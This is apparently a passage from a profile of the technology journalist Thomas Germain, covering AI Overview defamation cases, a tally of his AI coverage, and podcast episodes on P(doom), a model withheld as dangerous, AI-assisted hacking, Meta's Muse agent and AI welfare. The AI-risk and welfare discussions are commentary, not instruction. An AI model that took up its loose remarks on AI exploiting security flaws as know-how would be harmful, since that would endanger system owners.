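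The hot dog experiment is a poor example of Germain's own legal point. Google repeated almost verbatim a falsehood that Germain had written, so it could argue that the information came from somebody else. The argument against immunity is stronger when the AI generates the false claim itself, as Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges happened to it. The company is suing Google over a false statement in an AI Overview that regulators were investigating it, and it put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. The case has not settled whether Google is immune. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, reported in January that a federal judge had ruled only that Google was too late in moving the case out of state court.

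Losing Section 230 would not make a company liable for every error. In an American defamation case, a public figure must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses how the conservative activist Robby Starbuck hopes to prove this against Google. Someone who bought the wrong gummies would need a different claim, since bad product advice does not defame the buyer.

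The protection may also be shrinking. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability rather than an immunity from being sued. The case concerned social media companies. Masnick (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, published on the technology policy site Techdirt, that the law's main benefit was to end bad cases early, before they became expensive.

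A court in Munich has gone further than any of these American cases and held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews. Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW that the judges considered the overview "a self-contained statement", separate from the pages it drew on. Google had argued that users could check the linked sources themselves, much as Germain advises, but the court did not accept that as an excuse. German courts don't apply Section 230, so the decision sets no precedent for American courts. Google said it would appeal.

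## How AI came to fill the column and the podcast

In autumn 2026, AI was the main subject of just over half the segments on Germain's podcast. It was the subject of between a third and a half of his articles in a small sample from that summer. Notices about his earlier jobs did not list it among his subjects. AI is now his largest single topic, though it dominates his podcast more than his writing.

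### Counting the articles

The evidence for the earlier years is thin. When Germain joined Gizmodo in 2022, Talking Biz News gave his beat as privacy, advertising technology and algorithms, and Roush listed the same three subjects when Germain left in March 2024. The one dated Gizmodo byline from 2022, which Dissent reposted, was on the story about Apple's analytics switch. These descriptions don't show how often he wrote about AI, and a reporter covering algorithms in 2023 would have found it hard to avoid chatbots. The facial recognition software in the 2019 Facebook investigation was also a form of AI, although the story was about consent. Some of the apparent change may therefore be in what people call AI.

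The directory profile *Thomas Germain* lists eight items for 2026, all from July and August, and two of them are translations of other articles on the list. Of the remaining six, the articles on fake animal videos and voice-cloning scams are plainly about AI. An article about robots that ask for tips is a third if automated coffee bars count as AI.

The other three cover different subjects. One explains what weakens a Wi-Fi signal. Microwave ovens leak radiation at 2.4 gigahertz, a frequency many routers use, while aquarium water absorbs radio waves and mirrors redirect them. The article recommends putting the router somewhere central and high up. Another is about whether people are developing a "phone body", with a bent neck, a weak grip and poor eyesight. It attributes rising short-sightedness to spending less time outdoors rather than to looking at screens up close, and suggests holding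 screens at eye level and taking more breaks.

The third is about the TikTok Farlands, strange videos that the platform's algorithm normally suppresses and users find by searching for random codes. Some contain AI-generated horror imagery, but researchers in the article describe the trend as a revolt against algorithmic feeds.

With only six articles, reclassifying one moves the share about AI by 17 percentage points. The list is also incomplete, since a weekly column alone would normally produce eight or nine pieces in two months. The directory's subject tags for Germain include misinformation, health and criminal justice, but not AI. The samples don't cover the period between his departure from Gizmodo in March 2024 and the start of the column in February 2026, so they can't show when AI became his main subject.

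### AI as an everyday problem

The first Keeping Tabs column covered the AI inside phone cameras, which many people use without noticing. DIYPhotography's *The Invisible AI Editor Inside Modern Smartphone Cameras* summarises a BBC report on the same subject, presumably Germain's. A phone blends several exposures, reduces noise and adjusts colours, then uses neural networks trained on millions of images to enhance parts of the scene. Blending exposures uses light that reached the camera, but some systems also recognise a face and fill in details that the sensor did not record, based on what the software expects to be there.

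The summer articles are similar in approach, although the directory does not show which of them ran under the Keeping Tabs name. In the article about codewords, a scammer used a fake recording of Elizabeth Benz's son to press her for $7,500. Experts recommend that families agree on a memorable codeword that is hard to guess, and ask for it during any unusual call. This works because the recording that software uses to copy a person's voice doesn't contain the codeword.

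According to *Thomas Germain*, the article shows how panic in the person who answers the phone can override precautions already in place, so the experts also tell families to practise. They list warning signs that work without a codeword: pressure to act at once, requests for cash, Bitcoin or gift cards, and attempts to stop the victim from talking to anyone else.

The headline of the article on animal videos says that AI has "ruined" them, and the article argues that people enjoyed clips of pets because they were real. Viewers are now cynical, and people who film real animals struggle to compete with automated production. Some viewers respond to a clip as though it were real even when they know it is fake, and experts worry that this habit could carry over to fabricated images of politics or crime. That prediction is based on recent viral examples, and the directory's summary mentions no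 measurement of it and no advice for viewers.

The article's main finding about tipping robots is that it is often unclear who gets the money. Tipsy Robot, which runs robot bars, and Artly Coffee both say that tips go to their human staff, but a customer at the screen can't check this, much as an iPhone owner couldn't check what Apple's analytics switch did. Some experts fear that the practice could exploit workers and spread American tipping customs further, while others say that robots ease labour shortages and that a service fee can reasonably pay for maintenance. Artly removed its automatic prompts after customers complained, and the article suggests that customers' resistance may decide whether such prompts last.

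### The Interface

The podcast also started with an AI story. Its first episode, on 12 February 2026, was about a feature from the doorbell company Ring that uses AI to look for lost dogs. Podcast Rex's *A Missing Pet Miracle or a Tool of the Surveillance State?* describes Germain, Karen Hao and Nicky Woolf debating whether the feature would reunite pets with their owners or help build a surveillance network. The episode reached number one in Apple's technology podcast chart.

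The second episode covered the hot dog experiment, data centres and Elon Musk's plans for the internet. Podcasting Today's *BBC Studios new tech podcast series The Interface makes No.1 in UK* lists Claude among the chatbots that reported the championship as fact, but Gizmodo's account contradicts this.

In the first season, the three hosts usually discussed two or three stories in about 40 minutes. They kept to their "no guests" rule until 21 May, when Hao was away and Brandy Zadrozny, a reporter at the American news channel MS NOW, joined the other two. Most episodes in the second season run about half an hour. Germain's new co-host, Jessica Maddox, teaches media studies in Georgia and previously spent seven years at the University of Alabama, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Social Media with Dr. Jessica Maddox* (2026).

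Six of the first eight episodes of the second season had at least one segment about AI. The table divides each episode into segments using the BBC's notes. A segment counts as being about AI if its main subject is an AI product, the AI industry or an effect of AI.

| Episode (2026) | Segments | About AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Predictions of an AI catastrophe; Meta's Muse agent; 90-second dramas | 2 of 3 |
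| 7 October | Frances Haugen on Facebook and a film about her | 0 of 1 |
| 14 October | AI welfare; whether going viral is over | 1 of 2 |
| 21 October | Deleting childhood videos; rumours that bots had vanished | 0 of 2 |
| 28 October | Repetitive AI stories; mystical TikTok videos | 1 of 2 |
| 4 November | Instagram's long videos; the AI investment bubble; an AI voice | 2 of 3 |
| 11 November | Hacked refrigerators; AI on school laptops | 2 of 2 |
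| 18 November | AI consciousness | 1 of 1 |

That makes nine of 16 segments. The refrigerator story is the most debatable, because the notes include a discussion of AI-assisted hacking but no statement that the attackers used AI. Without it, the count is eight of 16 segments, still across six episodes. A stricter count, of only the episodes with "AI" in the title, gives four of eight.

AI was already common in the first season. Each of the last 11 episodes, from 16 April to 25 June, had at least one segment on AI. By the same method, AI was the main subject of 14 of their 31 segments, or 18 counting four borderline cases such as driverless taxis and fusion power for data centres.

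Hao did much of that AI coverage. The BBC's notes link her alone to five segments in those 11 episodes, all about AI, including its use in hiring and the gig work of training models. They link Germain alone to four, two of which were about AI. One covered Apple's rebuilt assistant Siri, and the other covered how to use AI without losing the habit of thinking. His remaining two were about cars that collect data on their drivers and an app that deliberately delivers messages slowly. In the second season, Germain took on more of the AI stories, while Maddox explained short dramas, laws on family vlogging and superstition on TikTok.

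The segment on thinking contains some of his clearest advice about AI, which the notes summarise as using it as "a coach, not a crutch". The worry is cognitive offloading, in which people hand a mental task to a tool and may get worse at doing it themselves. The notes mention early research that found lower brain engagement when people wrote with AI. This doesn't establish a lasting loss of ability, but the advice takes little effort to follow.

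### Catastrophe and regulation

On 30 September, after prominent technology workers had warned of an AI apocalypse, Germain and Maddox discussed *P(doom)*, a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They contrasted warnings from Evan Hubinger, a safety specialist at Anthropic, with the view of the computer scientist Yann LeCun that the risk is close to zero.

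The hosts also discussed where the numbers come from and why some experts think they are based on "vibes rather than science". There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so each number depends on a chain of judgements about how capable AI will become, whether people can control it and what it would do if they couldn't. That is a good reason not to treat a P(doom) as a measurement, but it applies to LeCun's estimate as much as to Hubinger's, so it does not show that the risk is small.

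The BBC's notes do not record which of the two Germain found more convincing, or his own P(doom). The nearest thing to a position is the programme's collective view of an earlier warning. In April, Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public. In the BBC's notes for that week, written as "we at The Interface", the programme urged caution and compared the AI industry to the boy who cried wolf. It argued that "too dangerous" can be both a safety claim and a publicity strategy, and asked how anyone was independently verifying what the model could do.

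It is reasonable to ask for independent evidence, as Germain had long done with privacy claims. The argument about publicity is weaker, because a company can profit from a warning that is true, and a real danger can follow false alarms.

By November the programme was taking one AI danger more seriously. Hackers had reportedly raised the temperature of supermarket refrigerators in France and of freezers at a US Army base in Arizona, spoiling food worth millions of euros. Germain and Maddox asked whether AI would soon let almost anyone find and exploit old security flaws. They also asked whether the opposite prediction, that AI will fix every weakness, is just as overhyped. The outcome depends partly on whether attackers or owners act first. AI can find a flaw for either, but the owner still has to install the repair, which may be slow on an old refrigeration system. The notes do not include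 the hosts' conclusion.

In September, the hosts asked why AI companies were calling for regulation just before the US midterm elections. A company might want regulation because it fears its own technology, because it hopes to shape the rules, or both, but its motive would not settle whether the rules are needed. The following week Haugen, who leaked internal Facebook documents in 2021, argued for "practical, moderate oversight" of technology companies and gave advice to workers at AI labs who might have to decide whether to do as she did. Germain's own recorded views on regulation cover only the narrower question of liability. He has argued that companies could be responsible for what their chatbots tell people.

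### Permission and control

Germain's earlier subject, privacy, and his newer one, AI, overlap most directly in his trial of Muse, a personal AI agent from Meta. Agents carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Muse can negotiate bills and buy things for its user, but it needs access to the user's accounts to do so. Germain gave it his calendar and 20 years of email, then discussed with Maddox what such agents mean for privacy and the future of the internet. They also discussed flaws that emerged within days of the launch.

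Meta told the programme that Muse was "designed to be safe, secure and private". It said it had tested the agent extensively, fixed the vulnerabilities identified and delayed the release for months to make further checks. It also said users have complete control over what Muse can access, and that the agent can't read messages without explicit permission.

The BBC's notes don't mention any test of those assurances like the ones researchers ran on Apple's and Facebook's settings. Germain's trial shows how much an ordinary user can hand over, but not what Meta does with it. Even if the permission setting works perfectly, it covers only the user's consent, and twenty years of email contains messages from many people who never agreed to let an AI read them. Germain raised a similar point on 21 October when he asked what smart glasses, always-on listening devices and chatbots mean for people who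 have not consented to being recorded.

In the episode about the AI investment bubble, he also explained why a collapse could put people's private conversations with AI at risk. The notes don't include his reasoning, but one plausible danger is that a failing company would sell its stored conversations along with the rest of the business.

The November segment on schools covered Google's message to American schools that they could switch off AI on students' Chromebook laptops, but would lose Google Search if they did. The company said the two were now too closely linked to separate, and that the change gave schools more choice. The hosts discussed what this shows about Google's hold on schools and whether AI helps struggling pupils or makes cheating easier.

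### AI welfare

*AI welfare* is the question of whether AI systems could have interests that people ought to consider. Germain and Maddox discussed it on the podcast on 14 October, after Anthropic said its Claude models would be able to end conversations with needlessly cruel users. They asked why AI companies increasingly talk about welfare, and what would happen to people if the industry began to weigh a model's wellbeing against theirs. They also covered the research behind the idea and an online backlash over an "AI torture chamber".

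Five weeks later they interviewed Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who directs the Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy at New York University. He explained the terms *consciousness*, which usually means having any subjective experience, and *sentience*, which usually means being able to feel good or bad. A being that saw colours but never enjoyed or suffered anything would be conscious but not sentient in this sense.

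Sebo says that nobody knows whether any AI is conscious. He argues that if there is a serious possibility that some systems will be, people should study it and prepare now, because they waited too long with animals and the climate and then had to scramble. He also argues that calling a system "just software" does not settle whether it could be conscious, because the phrase describes what the system is made of, and the dispute is about whether software could support experience.

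The hosts pressed Sebo on whether people should solve human problems first. This objection is strongest if AI welfare takes money and attention away from people who are certainly suffering. It is weaker against his immediate proposal, since a modest research programme would require far less sacrifice than granting AI systems protections that might conflict with human interests.

The hosts also asked whether anyone can trust AI companies to answer these questions. A company that trains a chatbot can influence how it describes its feelings, so those descriptions are poor evidence either way. The company also has a commercial interest in the answer, because a product that seems conscious might attract users, while one with recognised interests might be harder to sell. Both problems are reasons for independent research, which fits Sebo's call to prepare. The notes attribute the objections to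 both hosts and do not record whether Sebo's answers persuaded Germain.
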